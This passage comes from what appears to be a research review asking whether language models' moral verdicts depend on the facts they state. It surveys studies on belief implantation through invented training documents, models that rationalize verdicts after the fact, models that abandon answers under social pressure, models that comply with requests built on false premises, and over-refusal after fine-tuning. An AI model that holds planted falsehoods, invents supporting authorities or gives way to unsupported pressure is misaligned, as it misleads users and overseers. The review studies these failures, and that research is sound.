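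Later work also supports Zhang and colleagues' other finding, that models make mistakes about things they know. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" for an error that persists however the question is worded, probably because the model lacks the fact, and "semantic illusion" for an error on a question that the model answers correctly in another form. According to *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026), nearly 70% of hallucinations in reasoning models (models that write out long working before they answer) involved facts that the model had learned but got wrong because of something in the preceding text. If moral questions are similar, models have much of the information they seem to lack but fail to use it.

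### False claims that become conclusions

Several studies from 2026 trace false claims through longer tasks. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) examines systems that search the web and write reports. In Google's and OpenAI's systems, more than 57% of the errors that led to further errors occurred in the first third of the work. In an open-source system, errors tended to come later. The researchers inferred from the content which errors led to others, for example when a later claim followed logically from an earlier false one, so some of the links may be coincidental.

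*MedBench v5* (2026) tests clinical models by leaving out information, delaying it or contradicting it. This hardly changed how often three models made unsupported claims. But when evidence was missing or late, the models were worse at dropping a false claim, which could then become a wrong diagnosis.

A false claim can also become harder to detect as it passes from one model to the next. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes a chain of models in which a raw number at the first stage becomes an approved conclusion by the fourth. GPT-4o's ability to detect the false claims fell by 21.1 percentage points along the way, and 23.7% of them were never detected. A check at the first handover caught 75.4%, because the false figures were still plain numbers that could be compared with the correct ones. The same could happen with moral advice. A reader can easily check "the risk is 90%", but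 has no number to look up after reading only "you should warn his family".

These studies make the forward route plausible for moral questions, but they measure errors in reports, diagnoses and data. Researchers still need to show that factual errors affect moral verdicts in the same way they affect diagnoses.

### Changing only the fact

An experimenter can tell the two routes apart by changing one fact that the stated principle makes decisive, such as the base rate in the clinician's case, and keeping everything else the same. The verdict should switch on the forward route but not on the backward one.

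A single change in verdict proves little, since models don't always give the same answer to the same question. The experimenter has to repeat the original question to see how often the verdict changes anyway. She also has to test a version with an irrelevant detail changed, such as the colour of the waiting room. If changing the colour changes the verdict as often as changing the base rate does, the model isn't responding to the base rate.

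Few studies of moral judgement directly test whether a model's verdict depends on the facts it states. Most change a story's emphasis or wording, or the social pressure on the model, so we have to judge case by case how much we can infer about the role of facts.

### Evidence that facts make a difference

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, come fairly close to testing this. They started from 302 dilemmas in which a person could break a moral rule to achieve some good. In one, the only way to save a gang's hostages is to kill its leader. They made up to three altered versions of each dilemma. One spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, with a phrase such as "to prevent greater loss of life". Another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, such as family.

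They tested each of 22 models 60 times on every version, varying the question format and the order of the options so that neither could explain the results. In the original dilemmas, 19 of the models leaned towards keeping the rule. The alterations made nearly all of them more willing to break it, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that strictly followed the rules at first shifted about as much as the others.

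This counts against the strictest form of the verdict-first view, which holds that the type of case alone determines the verdict. It is weaker evidence that verdicts depend on the facts, because Sauter and Schirmer designed the alterations to leave the outcomes unchanged. The hostages' lives were already at stake in the original story, so a model that had already fully considered them had no new reason to kill the gang's leader. Only the change from strangers to relatives clearly adds a fact, and people disagree about whether that fact should matter.

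The shifts are also modest. A model that goes from breaking the rule 20% of the time to 30% will still give most users the same advice. In a survey on 20 of the dilemmas, 132 people shifted by similar amounts, but they responded most to relationships (12.2 points) and least to spelled-out consequences (8.3 points), while the models on average responded most to consequences. This doesn't show which group was right, since the dilemmas have no agreed answers.

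Stronger evidence for the forward route comes from an experiment that tested only factual beliefs. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave a model false beliefs and checked whether they appeared in its later reasoning. Their most effective method was to train Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented news stories, papers and other documents that treated a falsehood as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. One of the 24 falsehoods was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

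They then asked the model to write the code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's spending on equipment maintenance. These tasks depended on the fact but didn't mention it, and the model usually used the false temperature. Most of the other falsehoods also affected related tasks, apart from some that contradicted basic knowledge. Even among those, training a model to believe in a different law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

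The false beliefs were also hard to correct. Most persisted when the researchers told the model that its training had included something false, and when a second model argued against them for four rounds. Longer reasoning didn't help much either. In tests on Qwen3-32B, when the model settled on a belief early in its written reasoning, whether true or false, it rarely changed that belief later.

Slocum and colleagues never asked a model for a moral verdict in the evaluations they describe. The closest they came was a side test of whether a model would bring up a false belief unprompted. They had trained the model to believe that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had excellent trial results and unanimous backing during the approval process. In fact, the approval was controversial and the drug later came off the market. The researchers asked the model for help with a novel about a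 pharmaceutical salesperson who faces moral dilemmas, and it suggested a scene in which a doctor whose sister died of ALS reads about the drug's remarkable results. They recorded whether the model mentioned the drug but didn't ask whether anyone in the story had acted wrongly.

A belief implanted in this way resembles an outdated fact more than a claim the model makes up while answering, because the model has learned it from many documents that agree with one another. A made-up claim may be more like the falsehoods in Slocum and colleagues' other method, which stated them in the model's instructions. The model used those falsehoods in its tasks too, but it often gave them up when challenged. A model may therefore be less likely to give up outdated facts than invented ones when a user objects.

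### Verdicts that stay when a fact changes

The most direct evidence for the backward route comes from cases where changing a decisive fact does not change the verdict. Shelly Soffer and colleagues reported such cases in a 2025 paper on the pitfalls of language models in medical ethics. According to a press release from Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system where several of them work, they made small changes to well-known ethics cases and gave them to several commercial models. In one case, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child, and doctors must decide whether to override them. The researchers changed the story so that the parents had already consented, but many models still recommended overriding the refusal.

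The changed fact is fully decisive, because if nobody refused, there was no refusal to override. The press release gives no error rates, so "many" could mean most of the models or only several. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

The mistake also has more than one possible explanation. A model may have matched the case to a familiar verdict without regard to the parents' decision, as the verdict-first view predicts. Or it may have misread the story, filled in the refusal that this kind of story usually contains, and reasoned correctly from there, taking the forward route from a hallucinated premise. Soffer and colleagues also changed a riddle about a surgeon who can't operate on a boy because "he's my son". In the original, the surgeon is the boy's mother. Their version stated that the surgeon was his father, and some models still said the surgeon was his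 mother. That factual mistake involved no moral verdict, so misreading is a serious possibility in the transfusion case too.

Asking the model whether the parents consented would help to show whether a factual error is behind its advice. If it correctly answers that they did but still recommends that doctors override them, it has the fact and isn't using it. If it answers that they refused, correcting that error might be enough to change its advice.

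### Verdicts that change when the facts don't

A verdict can also change while the facts stay the same. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. It asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B who was at fault, and then varied the presentation of the posts and the question.

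When van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked models to explain their verdict before giving it, rather than after, 22.8% of the verdicts changed. When the models answered the same question three times, their verdicts varied on an average of 8.3% of posts. Explaining first also led the models to divide the blame, or to blame nobody, more often. Perhaps a model that has to give its verdict first commits to blaming someone and then produces reasons for it, whereas explaining first brings out reasons on both sides.

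But moving the instructions to another part of the prompt, without rewording them, changed nearly as many verdicts (22.5%). The effect of the order may therefore come from the change in format and have little to do with commitment. The order test also used 100 posts chosen to include equal numbers of each type of verdict, so it had a larger share of borderline cases than the full collection, where the researchers measured the 8.3%. For both reasons, the order test is only modest evidence of early commitment.

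The changes to the stories are more revealing. The table shows how often the verdict changed after each one.

| Change to the post | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Adding an irrelevant sentence, such as one about the weather | 8.1% |
| Adding that the other person has behaved this way before | 10.6% |
| Adding that the narrator has reacted this way before | 12.1% |
| Retelling the story in the third person | 27.3% |

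Many people consider whether someone has done the same thing before relevant to blame. Adding this fact changed only slightly more verdicts than adding a remark about the weather, while retelling the same events in another voice changed more than twice as many. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because a previous offence needn't be decisive, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that a retelling can subtly alter how responsible a person seems. Even so, these figures are hard to explain if the model identifies who did what and bases its verdict on that.

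In one post, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, because caffeine has often made her severely anxious. Three of the four models gave the verdict that nobody was at fault. The researchers then replaced his closing question, about whether he was wrong, with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong. His actions were the same in both versions, but three of the four models now gave the verdict that he was at fault. Claude's response described him as "paternalistic", and Qwen's described him as judgmental.

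Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the models' explanations are "verdict-conditioned rationalizations". This conclusion fits the tea case but goes a little beyond the evidence, because the new sentence may have made the man seem less considerate, and that impression could have produced both the verdict and the explanation. A person who hears someone insist that he did nothing wrong might react similarly.

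### Yielding to pressure

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested how models respond when someone pushes them towards an answer without offering any evidence. They told nine models that experts or most people favoured one of two options, which was sometimes correct and sometimes wrong according to a benchmark's answer key. They compared factual questions with moral questions from the ETHICS benchmark. The table gives averages across the models for the strongest wording. The last column is the average of each model's ratio of corrected answers to abandoned ones.

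| Questions | Correct before pressure | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 69.1% | 31.8% | 40.2% | 1.58 |
| Moral | 50.3% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 1.04 |

The models were more likely to move towards the truth than away from it on factual questions, but on moral questions they moved equally often in either direction. Kim and Flanigan describe this as a distinct failure, in which models lack a stable standard for when they should yield to moral pressure.

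The first column suggests a simpler explanation. The questions had two options, so 50.3% is about what guessing would give. If a model's answers are unrelated to the answer key, pushes towards the right answer and pushes towards the wrong one should affect it about equally, and its ratio will be close to 1 whatever its moral abilities. All nine models, from a tiny Llama to GPT-4o, scored between 47.9% and 53.4%. It would be surprising if they were all equally bad at ethics, so something may have gone wrong in turning the benchmark into two-option questions. Kim and Flanigan checked whether low confidence explained the results, and found that models often gave in even when they had been very confident in their moral answers. That doesn't rule out the simpler explanation, because a model can be confident in answers that don't match the key.

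More than a third of the moral answers changed even though the models were given no new facts about the case, and this result doesn't depend on the answer key. GPT-4o abandoned 13.1% of its correct moral answers, while the smaller GPT-4o mini abandoned 68.2%. So if a model changes its verdict after a user corrects a false premise, the new fact may not have caused the change.

Asking the models to reason before answering raised the share of correct moral answers they abandoned for a suggested answer from 37.1% to 50.7%. Kim and Flanigan sorted 500 explanations that models wrote when they switched to the suggested answer, half of them for moral questions. In 81.6% of the moral cases, the suggested answer led to errors in the reasoning itself. In another 16.0%, the reasoning reached the benchmark's answer, but the model still gave the suggested one. This mismatch was about twice as common on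 factual questions, at 34.8%.

This is suggestive evidence of the backward route, because the researchers know the suggested answer came before the reasoning. Some of the models may have treated an expert's endorsement as a reason in itself, which isn't absurd. But reasoning that a model writes after being given a suggested answer is a poor guide to whether that answer is correct.

### Knowing which facts matter

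A model's stated reasons are usually related to its choices. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas. They classified the reasoning by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. Overall, the stage of a model's reasoning was strongly associated with the action it chose (0.61 on a scale from 0, no association, to 1, perfect association).

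A few models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, appealed to high principles but chose actions that the researchers associated with lower Kohlberg stages. Kasat and colleagues regard this as incoherent, which is debatable because Kohlberg's stages classify the reasons for an action rather than the action itself. Two people can both refuse to steal a drug for a dying wife, one out of fear of prison and the other out of respect for property rights. The researchers also didn't change any facts within a dilemma, so even a perfect match between reasons and actions wouldn't show that either depended on the facts. A model could produce such a match by reaching its verdict first and then choosing reasons to suit it. Kasat and colleagues cite earlier work by Turpin and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, who found that models' written reasoning often misrepresents what led to their answers.

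Zhu and Lazar report the findings most favourable to models. The models they tested wrote scoring rubrics that covered most of the considerations in philosophers' rubrics for the same dilemmas. Across 100 cases and 11 models, 5,748 considerations appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 only in the philosopher's, even though Zhu and Lazar had picked cases where the philosophers seemed likely to have the most to add. They conclude that models identify relevant facts and weigh considerations at least as well as experts.

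The models did especially well at including criteria about distinguishing facts from assumptions. Such criteria appeared in only the models' rubrics 371 times and in only the philosophers' rubrics 55 times. So models can state that a good moral analysis shouldn't treat a guess as a fact, at least when someone asks them what such an analysis requires.

The claim about weighing rests on weaker evidence. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 rewrite the 44% of the philosophers' criteria that it flagged as too specific, and the models' average essay score then rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Some of the original criteria were probably unfair. But a vaguer criterion is easier to meet, and after the rewrite even small models scored nearly as well as the best ones. Zhu and Lazar say their results don't settle whether models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons.

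Their optimism is compatible with the studies with less positive results, because a model can list what matters without acting on it. It may write a checklist that includes "confirm what the parents have decided" and then recommend overriding parents who have consented. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues' models made false claims that they could identify as false on another occasion. This favours a position between the information and verdict-first views. Models often have the relevant moral and factual knowledge, but how a question is asked affects whether they use it.

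### The missing experiment

Researchers have studied each step from a false claim to a wrong moral verdict, but nobody appears to have traced a model's own factual errors through to its moral verdicts. *PHRBench* (2026) reviews research on what models do after a hallucination, including a study by He and colleagues showing that hallucinated content can change the outcome of later reasoning. Slocum and colleagues' experiment comes closest in design, but they chose the false beliefs themselves and didn't ask for moral verdicts.

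An experiment to fill this gap could begin with cases that state a principle precisely but omit a fact that the principle makes decisive. The bladder cancer patient's complaint against his oncologist would work if the model had to recall whether current guidelines recommend considering the drug. Each case needs a fact the researchers can check and a verdict that follows from it.

The researchers would have the model answer each case many times, stating its factual claims before its verdict, and would then check those claims. This would show how often the model's own errors accompany a wrong verdict, but not yet whether they cause it.

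To test whether the verdict depends on the stated facts, the researchers would take each answer with a decisive error and cut it off just after the false claim. They would replace the claim with the true one and have the model continue from there. They would also have it continue from the original false claim, since the verdict might change even without the correction. In a third version, they would keep the false claim but alter an irrelevant sentence, in case editing itself affects the verdict. They should also insert false claims into answers that had the facts right, because a model might be easier to mislead than to correct.

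Here is a constructed example of how the results might look. Out of 1,000 answers, 200 contain a false claim, and in 80 of these the error is decisive and the verdict is wrong. When the researchers substitute the true claim, 50 of the 80 verdicts change. When they leave the false claim in place and have the model continue, 8 change. The correction therefore accounts for about

50 − 8 = 42

of the 80 wrong verdicts, or 4.2% of all the answers. If the information view were right about these cases, nearly all 80 verdicts would change after the correction. If the verdict-first view were right, the number would be close to 8. In this example the two views would each be right about roughly half of the cases.

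Two further checks would make the result easier to interpret. The researchers could ask the model for only a verdict, before it writes anything else. If this verdict nearly always matches the one it later defends, the model was probably leaning that way before it stated any facts. They could also ask about the decisive fact in a separate conversation, to find out whether the model lacked the fact or had it but misstated it in this context.

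Outsiders usually can't edit the hidden reasoning of commercial models, so they would have to begin the experiment with open ones. A model might also repeat the false claim after researchers remove it, particularly if it learned the claim thoroughly in training. Slocum and colleagues' method offers a way around these problems. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents in which an old guideline is still in force and another on documents that report the new one, then ask both whether the doctor did wrong. The only intended difference between the copies would be the fact they had learned, so if their verdicts differed consistently in the direction the principle requires, that fact would be the likely cause. This wouldn't show how often models make such errors on their own, so the first experiment would still be necessary.

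## Whether retrieval and tool use correct the verdict

A researcher who knows the truth can replace a false claim in a model's answer with the true one. In ordinary use, the model has to get the true claim itself from a search engine, a document or a calculation, and then change its conclusion to fit.

### Five steps to a corrected verdict

Take the man with bladder cancer whose oncologist never mentioned sacituzumab govitecan. A model that relies on the 2024 European guideline will conclude that she wronged him, and under the current guideline that conclusion is mistaken. For a search to correct it, the model has to:

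1. notice that the guideline may have changed since its training;
2. ask the right question, which is what European guidance now recommends for this cancer after these treatments;
3. find a correct and current source, in this case the 2025 guideline;
4. accept that source over what it remembers;
5. revise the verdict, and drop the charge against the oncologist.

Any of these can fail while the others succeed. A model that searches only for whether the drug is still on sale may find its breast cancer approvals. Even with the right query, it may retrieve a page about the 2024 guideline, because old advice stays online. It may also quote the 2025 guideline correctly and still blame the oncologist, as the verdict-first view would predict.

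Suppose a model succeeds at each step 90% of the time. (The number is illustrative and comes from no study.) If the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 59%.

Making one of the steps perfect would raise this only to 0.9⁴, or 66%. Real steps are probably not independent, since a question that is hard to search for may also have poor sources. The model would succeed 90% of the time if all the failures fell on the same questions, and 50% of the time if no two failures fell on the same question.

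The 59% is the share of decisive errors that the model would correct. It excludes cases where a bad source replaces the model's correct premise with a false one.

### Factual accuracy with and without search

*WildSEEK* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude models with and without web search and found that search did not meaningfully improve their factual accuracy. With search, the models defaulted to an American point of view slightly more often overall, and only Gemini 3.1 improved significantly on this measure. This default could matter for moral questions that depend on local law, such as what an employer in Germany owes a sick employee.

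*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) reports that adding web search results helped models detect, locate and correct false statements, and made them less likely to say they were unsure. Stronger models gained only a little. Weaker models gained more, though they could still lag behind the best models working without search.

The two findings are compatible. *WildSEEK* tested leading commercial models, which probably had less room to improve. The other study also made the task easier, because it asked its models to look for false statements and the researchers supplied the search results. A model answering a question about a friend's conduct is not asked to check its own premises.

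Search does seem fairly safe. *Look It Up* (2025) compared the answers of two OpenAI and two Anthropic models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, with their built-in search on and off. Search seldom turned a right answer into a wrong one, but a substantial share of answers were still wrong after a search. The comparison covered only questions on which the model had chosen to search, so those failures must come from later steps, such as a poor query, a poor source, or a good source that the model didn't use. (Whether models search when they should is a separate matter, which *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) examines in five commercial products.)

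All of these studies tested models on facts. Guan and colleagues came closer to testing advice by asking which medical recommendation is current. Off-the-shelf tools that plan and run their own searches improved the models' answers only to a limited extent. Current guidelines are probably harder to find than most facts, because superseded versions are also real guidelines and often look just as authoritative.

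### What a calculator can fix

When the premise is an estimate, the model may need a calculator or a short program as well as a source. In the example of the clinician and her possibly dangerous patient, the program would compute

*p* = 0.9 × *b* / (0.9 × *b* + 0.1 × (1 − *b*)),

where *b* is the base rate of dangerous patients. With *b* at 1% it returns 8.3%. The formula can't be run without a base rate, so a model that uses it cannot ignore the base rate altogether, which was the mistake behind the 90% estimate.

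But the program contains no information about her clinic's base rate, so the verdict still depends on whether the model enters the right number.

The model also has to choose which calculation to run. Code would have added up the charity survey correctly, but the chatbots would still have needed to compare the age groups rather than the totals. A calculator would not have helped the simulated experts who misjudged the ransom either, because they misread the question.

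A program may help more by repeating the calculation for a range of base rates. The risk stays below 16% for every rate from 0.5% to 2%, so the clinician can remain as confident without knowing which of those rates is right.

### When the model has the new evidence in front of it

*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* tests how models respond after a search has succeeded. Min Zeng and colleagues used GPT-5 to compare successive versions of clinical guidelines and collected 1,709 recommendations that had changed. They then asked models for the current recommendation under three conditions: with the earlier recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, with only the earlier recommendation, and with neither.

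The researchers report success rates only for the models that had the updated evidence, so the study doesn't show how much the evidence improved on what the models would have said without it. It does isolate the last two steps, accepting the source and revising the conclusion, because the researchers had already found the right passage and told the model to update the old recommendation. The prompt also made accepting the source easier than usual by giving the year of the old recommendation and treating it as something to revise. When a model answers from memory, what it remembers isn't labeled this way.

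GPT-5 graded each response on whether it identified the direction of the change, was clinically correct, and included every clinically important part of the change. The table shows results for five of the fourteen models.

| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
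| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

Every model recognised far more changes than it fully incorporated. Even the strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a gap of 20 points. Larger models in the same family usually did better overall, but the gap didn't shrink by a statistically significant amount.

In the illustrative calculation, two steps at 90% succeed together 81% of the time. Sol's 77.9% is close to that when success requires that nothing important be missing. That standard is sometimes too strict for judging a verdict, because the missing part may not matter to the case. Suppose a new guideline recommends a drug only for patients with healthy kidneys, and the model leaves out the condition. It will wrongly blame a doctor who withheld the drug from a patient with kidney failure, but the omission won't affect its verdict if the patient's kidneys are healthy.

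Two physicians checked 300 of Qwen3 4B's responses, a sample weighted towards certain kinds of change. They judged that 277 recognised that the advice had changed, 238 were clinically correct and only 156 were complete. Since 62 were clinically wrong and only 23 missed the change, at least 39 recognised it and still gave the wrong advice. The physicians were slightly stricter about completeness than GPT-5, which had helped to build the test as well as grade the responses, so its grading doesn't seem to have exaggerated the problem.

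Qwen3 4B kept outdated advice in only 5.9% of its responses, whereas 41.5% were incomplete. Many of the mistakes were about detail, such as a dropped condition, the wrong group of patients, or a recommendation stated too strongly. When Zeng and colleagues told the model to prioritize the new evidence over the old recommendation, outdated advice fell to 4.3% and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. The share of complete responses rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%, which could be chance.

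The kind of change may matter too. Qwen3 4B fully incorporated 72.0% of changes that simply removed a recommendation, as the European urologists did with sacituzumab govitecan, but only 41.1% of those that replaced one recommendation with another. This difference deserves some caution because no other two kinds of change differed significantly in how often the model fully incorporated them.

These results measure recommendations, and a moral verdict would need one more inference, from what the guideline recommends to whether the doctor did wrong. They count against the simplest version of the information view, but they don't fit the verdict-first view well either, because the new evidence nearly always moved the models in the right direction.

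### False text that models accept

The text a model receives is sometimes false, and the error may come from the user's question. For example, "Was my doctor wrong to ignore the law that requires her to report this?" assumes that such a law exists. Linguists call this kind of assumption a presupposition, and a model that answers yes or no has accepted it.

For *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) wrote 1,104 questions in German, each assuming that a politician had taken part in a rival party's conference. One asked whether the far-right AfD resented that its co-leader had held a language course at the centre-right CDU's conference. Llama 3 8B replied that the AfD had taken it badly. The table shows how the models' answers divided.

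| Model | Rejected the assumption | Accepted it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.1% | 10.0% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.6% | 50.0% | 34.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.4% | 91.5% | 6.1% |

Sieker and colleagues deliberately made the assumptions implausible, so that a person would be expected to object. The models are old, two of them are small, and the differences between them are so large that the results provide little evidence about current systems. The test also measured only whether the models caught a false fact.

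A model may go along with a falsehood that it could have identified. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) used drugs whose brand and generic names the models could match almost perfectly, then made requests that treated the two names as different drugs. In an example from the hospital group Mass General Brigham's press release, *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts*, the model is told that Tylenol has new side effects and asked to write a note telling people to take acetaminophen instead, although they are the same drug.

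GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied with all 50 requests, and Llama 3 8B complied with 47. Llama 3 70B rejected the most, but still only 21, or 42%. (The press release mistakenly gives 42% as its rate of compliance.) The study measured compliance with a false premise rather than moral verdicts, though some of the resulting notes would contain instructions for people.

Two changes to the wording helped a great deal. When Chen and colleagues told the models that they could refuse, GPT-4 rejected 32 of the 50 requests and GPT-4o rejected 31. When they also prompted the models to recall how the two names were related, each model rejected 47 and gave the right reason. The researchers acknowledge that this fix requires somebody to know in advance which fact to bring up, and a person who knew that would seldom need to ask.

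False text can also come from a document, which is the greatest concern for retrieval. In a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested models on real hospital discharge notes with one fabricated recommendation inserted into each, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short cases written by physicians. According to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026), models accepted the false claim about 32% of the time overall, almost 47% in the discharge notes, and 9% in Reddit posts. Accounts differ on the number of models tested. Mount Sinai, which led the research, mentions nine in *Can Medical AI Lie?*, while the Reuters article and HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* give 20.

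One discharge note advised a patient with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this as ordinary guidance. Omar and colleagues measured whether models accepted a recommendation, but accepting a false one could also lead to a wrong moral verdict. Suppose the patient's daughter asks whether a nurse neglected her mother by not giving her the milk. If a model accepted the note and applied the principle that nurses should give patients the treatments that help them, it would blame a nurse who had done nothing wrong.

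Eyal Klang, one of the study's leaders, concluded that for these models the truth of a claim matters less than how it is written. The large gap between 47% and 9% does not clearly support that conclusion, because the discharge notes and the Reddit posts contained different claims. Models may have seen many popular myths debunked during training, but they could not have seen anyone debunk recommendations that the researchers had just made up. It is also sensible to trust a hospital note more than a stranger on Reddit, as long as one still notices when the note is wrong. To isolate the effect of the source, the researchers would need to put the same claim in both places.

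The effect of rhetoric was less predictable. Reuters reports that models were more likely to agree when the user claimed to be a senior clinician who endorsed the recommendation. But according to HealthExec, most of the ten fallacious styles of argument the researchers tried, such as circular reasoning and slippery slopes, made the models less likely to accept a false claim than neutral wording did. Perhaps bad arguments contain warning signs that calm clinical sentences lack.

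### How firmly models hold a supplied fact

Accepting a statement for the length of one answer is different from believing it. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false statements in a model's instructions, for example that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. They wanted to train a model to treat any such statement as its own knowledge, which would be useful for safety tests. Their results from before this training are more relevant here.

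In one set of 80 false facts, the original Qwen3 8B went along with the supplied fact in 30% of its responses. It did so without naming its instructions as the source in only 8% of responses. So when the model used a supplied falsehood, it usually told the reader where the claim came from, which lets the reader check the source. Readers lose that safeguard if the model passes on only its verdict.

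Sutradhar and Roger also used a technique that translates the original model's internal activity into words. Terms such as "false" and "wrong" appeared more strongly when the instructions contained a false fact than when they contained none. This suggests that a model can have some internal sign that a claim is false and still produce text that relies on it.

After the researchers trained the model on documents about 10,000 false facts, with each document's fact stated in the instructions, it treated new false facts as its own knowledge in 86% of responses to simple questions, up from 9%. It sometimes invented authorities to support them and dismissed the truth as outdated. The researchers trained for this deliberately, and the models they studied are small (7 to 27 billion parameters), so the result doesn't show how commercial models behave. It does show that developers can adjust how readily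 a model accepts claims in its input as true.

The trained model still gave up its false beliefs more easily than a model trained on thousands of documents about one falsehood. In this test, the user asked whether the model was sure, then claimed to have checked authoritative references that contradicted it. Backing down was correct here because the model's beliefs were false. But the user never produced the references, and the models that Kim and Flanigan tested often abandoned correct answers under similar pressure.

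### Accepting corrections and resisting falsehoods

Retrieval can correct a model's factual error only if the model favors the retrieved source over what it learned in training. This also makes the model more vulnerable to false sources.

Suppose that a document contradicts a model's premise on 100 occasions, and that the premise is right whenever the document is wrong. A trusting model accepts 90% of the documents that are right and 50% of those that are wrong. A stubborn model accepts 60% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The table gives the number of occasions on which each model ends up with a true premise.

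| Documents that are right | Trusting model | Stubborn model |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 72 + 10 = 82 | 48 + 18 = 66 |
| 40 of 100 | 36 + 30 = 66 | 24 + 54 = 78 |

The trusting model does better than the stubborn one when more than about 57 of the 100 documents are right, as they might be in a hospital's own library of current guidelines, and worse when fewer are. A developer who tests only whether a model accepts new evidence, or only whether it resists false claims, may therefore improve one and worsen the other without noticing.

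Chen and colleagues saw something similar when they trained two models on 300 illogical requests, each paired with the refusal it should have received. Out of 100 new illogical requests about cancer drugs, GPT-4o mini rejected 100, up from 12 before training, and Llama 3 8B rejected 99, up from 30. They gave the right reason for 79 and 70 of these rejections, respectively. But out of 20 reasonable requests, GPT-4o mini complied with only 15 and Llama 3 8B with only 12, and both refused more often than before training. Chen and colleagues consider this a successful balance because the models explained their refusals and kept their scores on general tests. That seems generous, since refusing a quarter or more of reasonable requests is a considerable drawback, although 20 requests are too few for a precise estimate.

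A model that could tell good documents from bad could avoid this trade-off by accepting more good ones and fewer bad ones. GPT-4's 47 correct refusals suggest that models can do this when something prompts them to compare a claim with what they learned in training. This comparison works less well for outdated facts, because what the model learned is what needs replacing. For those, it would have to rely on signs that a source is newer and supersedes the old one, such as a date or a notice of withdrawal.

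### Fetching moral rules

A system can also look up moral principles instead of facts. Han, Yeom and Kim (2026), in *IREA*, call this "normative RAG", where RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation. Their system takes a story about someone's conduct and searches a collection of short rules. One such rule is that people should consult their partners about major decisions that affect them both.

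An ordinary search is unreliable for matching stories to rules because they share few words. Han and colleagues therefore have a language model rewrite each story and each rule as a situation and a behaviour, and then look for the closest match. Another model reads the story and the matching rule and gives a verdict. Unlike the studies of search and supplied evidence, this one measured moral verdicts, by how often they agreed with the labels in two datasets.

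The table gives the accuracy of three models on Scruples, a dataset of moral dilemmas, with no rule, with the best-matching rule from a collection that included one written for each story, and with the best-matching rule from a separate collection of 2,000.

| Model | No rule | Rule from the matched collection | Rule from the separate collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.8% | 67.9% | 62.9% |
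| Gemma 2 9B | 63.0% | 69.7% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.7% | 71.8% | 66.4% |

The matched collection makes the method look better than it is. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the collection's rules by reading the stories, so a rule could convey Claude's opinion of the case to a weaker model. The separate collection, which Han and colleagues drew from Reddit posts about personal conflicts, is more like what a real system would have. With one rule from this collection, the two weaker models still improved, but GPT-4o mini did worse than with no rule. With ten rules, GPT-4o mini reached 72.0%, slightly better than with none.

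Gains were larger on NormAd, which tests norms of behaviour in different cultures. GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 80.1% to 95.3% with one retrieved rule. The gain is plausible because a model may not know what counts as rude in another country. But Han and colleagues left out the neutral cases, and in the remaining cases the rule often comes close to giving the answer.

Retrieving a rule changes the principle the model applies, so a better score on these tests is not evidence that factual errors caused the original verdicts. But rules can't be fully separated from facts. In one Scruples story, a man decides to leave his girlfriend, who never trusted him in their years together, after seeing what looked like a photo of her with another man. The rule written for this story is that you should leave a partner who refuses to trust you "despite your faithful behavior and honesty". Whether he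 was faithful and honest is a question of fact, and a model that applies the rule without checking assumes he was. The system failed to find this rule and returned one about taking intimate photos of an ex, which shows that asking the right question can be as hard for rules as for facts.

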